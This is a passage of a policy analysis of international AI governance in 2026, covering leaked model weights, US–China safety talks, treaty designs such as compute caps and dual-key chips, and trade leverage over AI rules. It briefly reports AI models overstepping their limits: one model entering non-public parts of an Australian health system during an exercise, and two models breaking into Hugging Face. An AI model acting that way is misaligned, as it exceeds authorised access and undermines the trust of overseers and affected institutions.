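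Published weights are the hardest subject to negotiate, because the Chinese companies with the most to give up are the ones that publish them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, writes that many poorer countries cannot train large models and depend on open ones, so they would have reason to oppose an agreement between Washington and Beijing to restrict open models. He expects restrictions without alternatives to push users towards less visible channels, and proposes controls built into chips, overseen by an international body.

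Developers have already learned that they can do little after a leak. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model on condition that they did not share it. Within about a week, someone posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running the model on laptops. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models.

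A leak also makes it legally harder for the owner to stop strangers from using the weights, because they are no longer secret, though the owner can still sue the thief. Safeguards inside the model do not solve the problem either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

Sanctions face the same difficulty with Kimi K3. The three agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot then published it. If the allegation is true, freezing Moonshot's assets might discourage the company from doing it again, but everyone who has downloaded K3 would still have it.

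An agreement could at least make a stolen model less profitable. TRIPS already lets the owner of a secret act against companies that knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that it was stolen. Governments could apply the same test to cloud providers and app makers and forbid them to sell services built on leaked weights. Large companies would probably obey, because they have assets a court can reach. Criminals and foreign armies would not, and they are the users governments worry about most.

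## Attempts to agree on AI safety standards

In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China discussed AI safety at the highest level, but by early December they had promised little beyond more talks and a way to warn each other. Rival governments may have more reason to agree on safety standards than on protecting model weights. An agreement on weights would mainly protect the companies that own them, while safety standards would also protect the public from accidents and misuse.

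### What governments had agreed by December 2026

| Date | Measure | What it commits anyone to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Meet again in November and set up the channel | What counts as an incident, and what follows a warning |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary steps by the companies | Minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
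| 19 November | Trump and Xi on military AI | Nothing in a joint text | Which decisions need a human, and how to check |
| 21 November | Geneva decision on autonomous weapons | Experts draft rules within two years | Whether the rules will be binding |

None of these obliges a government to test a model, restrain a developer or admit a foreign inspector.

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials for trade talks in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

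Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington that week, and their governments published matching statements, but with different terms for AI. The White House, which now calls all AI "super intelligence", said both leaders had agreed to use that term, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

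China accepted the channel without any public threat, which suggests that both sides wanted it. But the channel required little of them, and the trade talks may have helped, since the two countries extended their tariff truce by two months at the same summit. The White House also limited the dialogue's scope. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

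By 17 November the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or when the November round would take place (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Bessent expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models, but China's public summary did not mention them. By early December no public reports had appeared that the round had taken place. An earlier AI dialogue, under President Biden, met in Geneva in May 2024 and lapsed after the US administration changed.

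The promise about military AI is even less definite. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applies this to any military decision and then only to major operations. A rule limited to major operations would still let a drone choose its own targets in a minor one.

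The official Chinese accounts do not include this promise. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention weapons. A longer account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm goods and energy as fields for more cooperation.

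Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a written declaration on nuclear weapons that day. It repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new promise on AI goes much further than that. However, Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

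Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, and after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reported that the United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and that Russia had also resisted binding rules. The Geneva meeting took place under a 1980 convention whose members decide by consensus, so either country could still block the text.

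Within the United States, the government has relied on promises by companies. Under the timetable of the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The audits could help a later treaty by giving the US government evidence of its companies' practices to show other governments. But no foreign government is a party to the accord, so it gives China no reason to do the same.

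### Why safety is different from copyright as a thing to trade

Britain protected French novels to get the same protection for its own authors in France, although British readers paid more as a result and French authors gained. Testing AI models before release also costs a country money and delays its models, but much of the benefit stays at home because its own people are the most likely to use those models and be harmed by their faults. Each country may therefore want a testing rule even if others don't adopt one.

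A safety rule that a government would follow anyway is easier to accept but harder to use in a bargain, because a promise to follow it is worth little to the other side. Withdrawing that promise is also a poor punishment. If France stopped protecting British novels, British printers could copy French ones in return, and their customers would get cheap books. But if China stopped testing its models, the United States would only put itself in more danger by letting American companies skip their tests too. Governments will usually have to retaliate over safety in other areas, such as by imposing tariffs or refusing to sell chips.

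Breaches are also harder to detect than pirated novels because they happen inside companies. For example, OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the September agreement would require China to report a similar intrusion by a Chinese company's model into an American agency's system.

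The harm from a breach may also spread well beyond the parties. Belgian reprinting hurt French publishers and benefited readers elsewhere, whereas a model that helps criminals make a biological weapon could endanger countries that have no AI industry and signed no agreement. Each government has a reason to care about the others' standards but may ignore the harm to foreigners when setting its own.

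Suppose AI safety testing costs a country 2 a year, and skipping it creates a yearly risk *p* of an accident that would cost each of two countries 100. A government that counts only its own losses will test without any promise from the other if 100*p* is more than 2, meaning the risk is above 2%. For the two countries together, testing is worthwhile if 200*p* is more than 2, meaning the risk is above 1%. Between 1% and 2%, neither government will test unless it gets something in return, although both countries would be better off if both tested. They face the same problem as two countries that copy each other's books only when the risk is in this range.

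### Shared danger and the temptation to race

The argument for doing without threats is that advanced AI is already so dangerous that governments will restrain it for their own sake. Bessent made a version of this argument when he said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who also see room for cooperation on weaknesses both countries share, such as poor cybersecurity.

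The ozone treaties are the best precedent for this view. In the 1980s the US government estimated that cutting American use of ozone-destroying chemicals would bring the country more benefits than costs, even if no other country did the same. It signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country eventually joined. Countries had a reason to join beyond the shared danger, because the protocol barred members from trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Few factories made the chemicals, so governments could keep count of them, and the chemical industry was developing substitutes.

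Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969 without a treaty, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built a larger programme than before. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. It kept making the weapons, although it had good reason to fear them, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

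In AI, the advantage of moving first makes skipping tests more tempting. Suppose that skipping tests also gives a country a lead worth 3, which its rival loses. Skipping is now worth 5 instead of 2, so a government will test on its own only if the yearly risk is above 5%. The two countries together would still be better off testing at any risk above 1%, because one side's lead is the other side's loss. The race therefore widens the range of risk in which they need an enforceable agreement from 1–2% to 1–5%.

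Leads in AI are short, so they are easy to lose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Bessent, in the same interview in which he praised the understanding with Xi, said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

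Governments would also have to agree on the size of the risk. If Washington put it at 6% and Beijing at 0.5%, Washington would test anyway and Beijing would see no reason for a rule. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower chance, and governments are much harder to persuade to make sacrifices when experts disagree this widely.

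### Proposals that rely on reciprocity

If shared danger is not enough to make countries comply, an agreement needs some penalty for cheating. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed certifying countries and having certified countries restrict trade with uncertified ones. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty to stop companies building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) until they can do so safely. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asked how such a treaty should end and mentioned schemes in which governments hold the keys to one another's AI computers.

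| Proposal | Trigger | Penalty | Detection | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying countries (Trager and colleagues) | A country's regulation falls below the international standard | Certified countries refuse goods made with its AI, and may refuse to sell it chips | International audits of the country's regulation | A country can go without a certificate if it accepts the loss of trade |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training a model with too much computing power, or banned research | Sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of the project if necessary | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | Limits end once experts agree that methods for controlling superintelligence work |
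| Treaty with a planned end (Finke) | Training above an agreed limit | Mainly damage to the country's reputation | Monitoring of computing power | Review after a fixed term, or withdrawal at four months' notice |
| Shared hardware keys | One side believes that the other has cheated | The cheater's AI computers stop, or the other side's limits lift | Reports from the chips themselves | Either side withholds its key |

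### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries whose rules for civilian AI, and enforcement of those rules, meet an agreed standard. National regulators would oversee individual companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. The EU's AI Act also makes compliance a condition of market access, but it applies to individual companies rather than countries.

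Aviation already works somewhat like this. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has rated countries on how well they supervise their airlines. It downgraded India in January 2014, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained the top rating in April 2015. Because the penalty fell on airlines, they had good reason to press the Indian government to fix the problem, as the Basel dye makers did when Germany threatened their exports.

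Certification does well on formal adoption and survival, because exporters in each certified country would lose sales if their government abandoned the rules. Nobody has to repeat the threat every few years, as USTR did with China. Enforcement is harder for AI than for aviation, where inspectors can check a regulator against detailed rules built up over decades. Experts still disagree about which tests show that an AI model is safe. As with the patent index, a country might then be certified for having the right laws, with little check on what its companies do.

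The trade penalty would be hard to limit, because by 2026 so many companies used AI that a ban on goods made with it could cover most of a country's exports. Customs officers could not tell from a shirt whether AI had helped design it, and domestic manufacturers would press them to assume that it had. A penalty this large would also be expensive for the importing countries. They would probably hesitate to use it against China or the United States, though it might work on smaller countries that depend on the importers' markets, as in the Section 301 cases.

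The plan also excludes military AI. It needs the support of the largest markets, but the United States is unlikely to support it at present. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### A ban on the largest training runs

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for countries that do not trust each other. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1, released nearly a year before the draft, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

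The treaty's main strength is that governments can count chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make. Members would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company reports, electricity use and intelligence work. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building.

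The two limits complement each other fairly well. Sixteen H100s working at half speed could do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a cheater could pass the 10²² limit in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. A cheater who wanted a large model quickly would have to hide a much bigger group of chips or link many small groups, and either would be easier to discover.

Research is much harder to control. Better algorithms let developers train a stronger model with the same number of operations, so a limit on computing power allows increasingly capable models over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. A mathematician can develop a new idea without a data centre, and one who works for a determined government is unlikely to report it. Secret biological research went on for almost two decades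 under similar conditions.

The penalties would also work better against other countries than against the United States or China. Together, the two could impose sanctions on a third country or disrupt a project there. But if one of them cheated, the other would have to punish a nuclear power that is also its partner on the council. China held out through four rounds of American tariffs in 2018 and 2019, so ordinary sanctions might not be enough, and disrupting a Chinese or American data centre could start a war.

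Scher and colleagues accept that the political will to adopt the treaty does not yet exist, and they propose building up to it in stages. They also accept that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty and expose some secrets to inspectors. In November 2025 they thought the treaty would be technically sufficient, but they warned that progress could weaken it, and models have improved a great deal since.

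The agreement's survival depends on its rule for ending the limits, which are meant to last until experts agree that they know how to control superintelligence. That could take decades. Governments would give up large economic gains during that time, and would have to accept a judgement that companies and officials on both sides would have strong reasons to influence.

### A treaty with a planned end

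Finke starts from this problem. A review of earlier treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons and the environment found that none specified the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and it should end. Most instead had rules for members leaving early.

One solution is to give the treaty a fixed term, after which members vote on whether to renew it. The date is easy to verify, but AI companies that expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last years buying chips and preparing to expand. Cooperation would weaken towards the end, as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. Finke proposes creating a new organisation at the start, which would spend the fixed term working out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members would then know when the review was due, but could not count on the limits ending.

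Finke would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. The period is based on the worry that a country outside the treaty might suddenly get enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires three months' notice. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences required six, and the United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, at a time when a battleship took about three years to build.

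A four-month notice period makes it easier to sign, because a government that can leave lawfully at short notice risks less by joining. But members can then rely on each other's promises for only four months at a time. That would be enough if both sides could restart their programmes equally quickly, but it would be a serious problem if one side had kept its data centres ready and the other had converted its own to different uses.

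Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, not because penalties are strong, though violations might lead to sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council. Reputation matters most to governments that expect to make many more deals. If a government thinks AI will soon make it so powerful that it no longer needs partners, it has less reason to care what they think. Finke's design is therefore good at helping a treaty survive while its members still want it, but does little to make them want it.

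### Chips that need both governments' permission

Hardware keys would make the penalty nearly automatic. Every AI chip in both countries would have a secure component that checks for a digital permit. Each permit would need signatures from both governments and expire after a week. If the United States found that China had started a forbidden training run, it would withhold its signature, and Chinese chips would stop when their permits expired. China would have the same power over American chips. The chips could also report the size of each training run, which would help detect cheating.

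A milder version would use the same hardware to make each country's limits depend on the other's. The chips in each country would be blocked from starting large training runs as long as they received proof that the other country's chips were under the same limit. If the proof stopped coming, the limits would lift. A government would risk little by complying, since it could not fall behind for more than a few days. It would also have less to gain by cheating, because the other side would begin to catch up almost at once.

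This avoids several problems with other kinds of retaliation. The penalty comes quickly, so slow detection no longer makes cheating profitable. Withholding a signature also does a government much less harm than a tariff on goods its own people buy, so the threat is easier to believe. And neither side has to win a ruling in an international court before retaliating.

But the stronger version would give each government enormous power over the other's economy. If hospitals, banks and armies ran on these chips, Washington could threaten to switch them off in a quarrel over Taiwan, and Beijing could do the same over tariffs. Neither government is likely to give a rival that power. Finke hopes countries will build such hardware but assumes in the analysis that they will not have it.

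The milder version avoids that danger, but if a software fault or a cyberattack interrupted the proof, both countries could begin racing before anyone found out why. A waiting period would help but would give a real cheater a few more days. Officials could use the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September to ask whether a signal had failed by accident.

Both versions also need chips that neither side can secretly alter. Existing chips lack the component, and a country could keep some of them outside the system. China is also developing its own AI chips and has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, so each government would have to trust a device its rival had made or agree on a design both could inspect. Engineers could start on that work before the governments agree on any limits, and a joint project would cost little if the talks later failed.

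## Access to markets and chips as a bargaining tool over AI rules

Governments already use access to markets and chips as leverage over one another's AI rules, even without a treaty. The European Union admits AI models to its market only if their developers obey its law, and the United States has threatened trade penalties over European digital rules. The United States and China have each cut off supplies that the other needs, then agreed to restore some of them.

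### What the EU demands of AI models

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Unlike the American chip act and the European database directive, it sets no conditions for a foreign company's government to meet, so it gives other countries little reason to pass similar laws.

The act has special rules for *general-purpose models*, the kind behind chatbots. Their developers must document each model, help companies that build on it understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act excuses most open-weight developers from some of the paperwork. It presumes that a model is among the most advanced if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of the most advanced models must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Xinhua's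 *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control among those risks.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model, order changes and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

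The office may find it hard to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

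Developers can also stay out of a market. Meta decided in 2024 not to release some of its models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But the EU market is big enough that most leading American labs have chosen to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and Meta refused.

### American threats against European digital rules

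American complaints have focused on other European laws. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest online platforms treat rivals, the Digital Services Act covers illegal and harmful content, and several countries tax the revenue of big internet companies.

In July 2025, at a meeting in Turnberry, Scotland, the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its goods. In the joint statement that followed, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" without naming any of these laws. That December USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and listed SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Tariffs cannot reach companies that sell software, so this threat gave the US a new way to put pressure on the EU. In AFPC-USA's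 *The Singular Power of U.S. Section 301* (2026), the trade researcher Deborah Elms warns that digital cases could lead to penalties through licensing or taxes as well as tariffs.

In April 2026 Greer, the US trade representative, said Washington was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission for the first time (ITIF, 2026, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*). ITIF wanted a Section 301 case ready should those talks fail. In June the European Parliament voted 440 to 151 to approve the tariff cuts that the EU had promised at Turnberry (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*).

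On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. It found that Google favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Google had 60 days to change these practices (冯, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, 2026). The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

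USTR had apparently not opened that case by early December, but in October Washington repeated that it would not lower its tariffs on European steel unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the act, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). In November USTR proposed a 15% tariff on European goods, but it gave excess factory capacity as the reason (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). Because that tariff would apply whatever Europe does about Google, it gives Europe no reason to change its digital rules.

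### What the EU changed, and who had asked

The EU relaxed the AI Act in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. The main change, described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), was a delay to the rules for *high-risk systems*, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. The rules for most of these systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products start a year later than planned, on 2 August 2028.

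The table compares the Omnibus with other decisions the EU and its members faced.

| European rule | American position | European business | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | Wanted lighter AI rules in general | Large companies asked for a two-year pause | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| General-purpose models | Objected to the code of practice | The same companies asked for a pause | Kept, with enforcement on schedule |
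| Digital Markets Act | Threatened tariffs | Divided | Kept and enforced against Google |
| National digital taxes | Threatened 100% tariffs | Little united lobbying | France kept its 3% tax |
| Network fees | Wanted a promise not to charge them | Telecoms companies wanted them | The EU promised not to adopt them |

American threats probably did not drive the Omnibus, since the EU kept the general-purpose rules, which fall mainly on American labs, and widened the AI Office's powers. The rules it delayed were the high-risk ones, which burden European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as foreign suppliers. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, signed a letter calling for a pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed the delay that November.

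European businesses also had a practical argument, because many of the technical standards they needed to comply did not exist yet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, connects the Omnibus to worries about Europe's competitiveness, which Mario Draghi's report for the Commission had made prominent. She thinks the EU gained time without fixing the act's real faults.

American pressure could still have mattered in ways the statute does not show. American companies sell high-risk systems and also wanted the delay. The Google fine was also small for a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, about $40 billion for Google's parent company. The Commission may have kept the fine low to limit the dispute, or because it considered the offence minor.

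Network fees are a better example of a concession under threat. European telecoms companies had lobbied for years to charge firms such as Netflix and Google for the traffic they generate, and the EU gave up that option in the joint statement of August 2025. It gave up little, since many member states already disliked the idea.

Canada gave up more than the EU. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and Canada cancelled the tax two days later. Goods exports to the United States are worth about a fifth of Canada's national income, compared with about 3% for the EU. In the older Section 301 cases, too, countries that depended more on the US market were far more willing to change their domestic rules. EU leaders have, if anything, become bolder. In late November they were open to a confrontation with Trump over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide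 is turning'* (2026), which summarised another POLITICO report.

### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China have bargained more evenly, because each controls something the other cannot quickly replace. American rules govern the export of the most advanced AI chips. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles.

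In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. In September the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule. The Entity List, the US export blacklist, had until then covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could buy restricted goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies.

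It quickly affected a third country. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to a listed Chinese company. The Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia on 30 September, and China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. Carmakers in Europe and Japan soon ran short of parts.

On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over some foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. When he and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, they agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and the October mineral controls for a year. Some of the two governments' other measures stayed in place, as the table shows.

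| | Suspended | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | The Affiliates Rule | The Entity List itself, and older limits on advanced chips |
| **China** | The October 2025 controls on rare earths, battery materials and related technology | Licences for the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025 |

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delayed the return of the American rule until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported the extension on 7 November, and on 9 November China extended its own suspension to 10 January as well (Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026).

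China made a similar choice about gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that matter for chips and weapons. It banned their sale to the United States in 2024 and suspended that ban in November 2025. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January but kept its ban on selling goods with possible military uses to the American armed forces (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

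This is the clearest current case of specific reciprocity. Each side suspended a named measure for the same period, and each can see whether the other is complying. An American magnet buyer, for example, knows within weeks if a Chinese licence office stops approving orders. Retaliation would also be quick, because neither government has repealed its measure. If neither acts, the American rule and the Chinese controls will take effect again in January.

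That default makes the exchange fragile as well as credible. The US manufacturing clause ended through inaction in 1986, but here officials in both capitals have to act each time to extend the truce. The first suspension lasted a year, and the second lasts two months. Short renewals limit what either side can lose if the other cheats, but they are too short for a carmaker to plan its magnet supply. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls the extension a reminder of who holds the switch, though in practice either government can let its restrictions resume.

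The truce has nevertheless survived new restrictions. The American limits on overseas computing power, which Chinese AI developers can rent when they cannot buy the best chips at home, took effect on 19 November. China still extended the gallium suspension five days later. Beijing may regard new chip limits as outside the bargain, or it may be waiting until January to respond. According to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026), Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again at the G20 summit, so Beijing had a reason to wait.

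After 13 months, the exchange has shown that the two governments can keep a simple bargain when each can hurt the other immediately. It contains no rules about AI, and neither side has yet tried to trade minerals or chips for a law on model weights or safety tests. Compliance with such a law would be harder to check.

Chips may also be losing their value as a reward. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government took 25% of the revenue, but China discouraged its companies from buying it. Offers of chips will matter less to Beijing as Chinese chips improve, just as China's threats to withhold minerals will weaken once other countries open mines and refineries.

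### Bans on Chinese models in government purchasing

Several governments have excluded Chinese AI from their own offices. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, as did American states including Texas and New York. The US defence act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and to keep contractors from using it on Pentagon work. These bans apply to what governments buy and use, and private companies in the United States remain free to run Chinese open-weight models.

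China favours its own suppliers too. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Since January 2026 Chinese government buyers have given domestic products a 20% price advantage in many tenders.

Neither side breaks a promise by doing this, because the WTO's agreement on government purchasing opens contracts only to suppliers from countries that have joined it. China applied in 2007 but has never agreed on terms with the members, so the United States owes Chinese suppliers no access. Access here is conditional, like protection under reciprocal copyright rules, and after almost two decades the prospect of American and European contracts has not brought China in.

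The bans on Chinese models are weaker bargaining tools still, because they set no condition that China could meet to end them. Governments adopted them because they feared that a Chinese company would pass data to the Chinese state or that its models would contain hidden faults. A DeepSeek official who wanted to win back Australian customers would not know what to change. Governments that wanted to use the bans to bargain would list requirements, such as storing data locally and letting the buyer's experts test the model, and readmit any company that met them.

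Bans on Chinese AI are hard to enforce against open-weight models. An office can block an app, but a contractor may build its product on a Chinese model that it runs on its own servers, and the buyer may never learn which model the product uses. Such a product sends nothing to China unless someone has tampered with it, so a ban on it is also harder to justify.

### Digital clauses in American trade deals

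Since 2025 the United States has also used tariffs to get smaller countries to make promises about their digital rules. In October 2025 Malaysia signed an agreement in return for limits on American tariffs. It promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and not to make companies hand over source code or other technology as a condition of doing business. It also promised to consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests. Cambodia accepted similar terms the same day.

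Trade agreement clauses on source code could limit AI safety rules. The agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, already forbids a member to demand source code, or the algorithm in it, before letting foreign software onto its market. Regulators may still ask for code for a specific investigation. A law requiring every developer to submit its model for inspection before sale might therefore break the rule, while an inspection after an accident would not. Nobody has settled whether model weights count as source code.

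American policy on such clauses has changed between administrations. In 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a similar rule in WTO talks, to leave room for regulating technology companies. The Trump administration has put the rule back into its bilateral deals.

The threat behind these agreements has already weakened. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, four months after Malaysia signed, but the duties that replaced them still gave governments a reason to keep their promises. AFPC-USA also reports that Malaysia, Indonesia and Bangladesh had seemed willing to accept tariffs in the high teens because they expected much higher tariffs on Chinese goods. If China's rate falls to about 20%, that advantage almost disappears.

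Britain's experience is a warning against tying technical cooperation to trade. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement under which their AI testing institutes would work together on measuring advanced models. By December Washington had reportedly suspended it over other disputes, including Britain's digital services tax and its food standards. Such linkage can weaken AI safety work as well as promote it, because a government can withhold a useful joint project during an unrelated trade dispute.

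### Mutual recognition

Under *mutual recognition*, each country accepts the other's safety tests, so companies do not have to repeat them. This arrangement rewards cooperation with easier access instead of punishing refusal. Usually, each country keeps its own rules but lets approved laboratories in the other country check products against them. In a deeper form, each country treats the other's rules as good enough, as the EU and the United States said in August 2025 that they intended to do for cars.

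Recognition can also be one-sided. Several of the new American deals commit the smaller country to accept American approvals for products such as medicines and cars without a matching American commitment. This benefits American exporters but gives the smaller country nothing to withdraw.

Software that ranks job applicants shows what full mutual recognition would take in AI. An American company might sell the same product to employers in New York and Paris. New York forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2025). The EU's high-risk rules will apply to the same tool from December 2027. For most hiring software, they let the developer assess its own compliance, but they demand much more of the developer than New York's rule does, including risk management, human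 oversight and suitable training data.

The two authorities would first have to agree on what to measure. A New York audit compares how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city requires the employer to publish the result but sets no pass mark. The EU sets no single formula. European privacy law also limits the collection of data on ethnic origin, so a French employer may be unable to supply the numbers a New York auditor needs.

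Even with an agreed formula, some test results would not apply in another country. The AI Act requires data that suit the place where people will use the system. A test on New York applicants is weak evidence of how the tool treats graduates of French technical colleges. Results for security, record-keeping and resistance to errors would carry over much better, because they depend mainly on the software.

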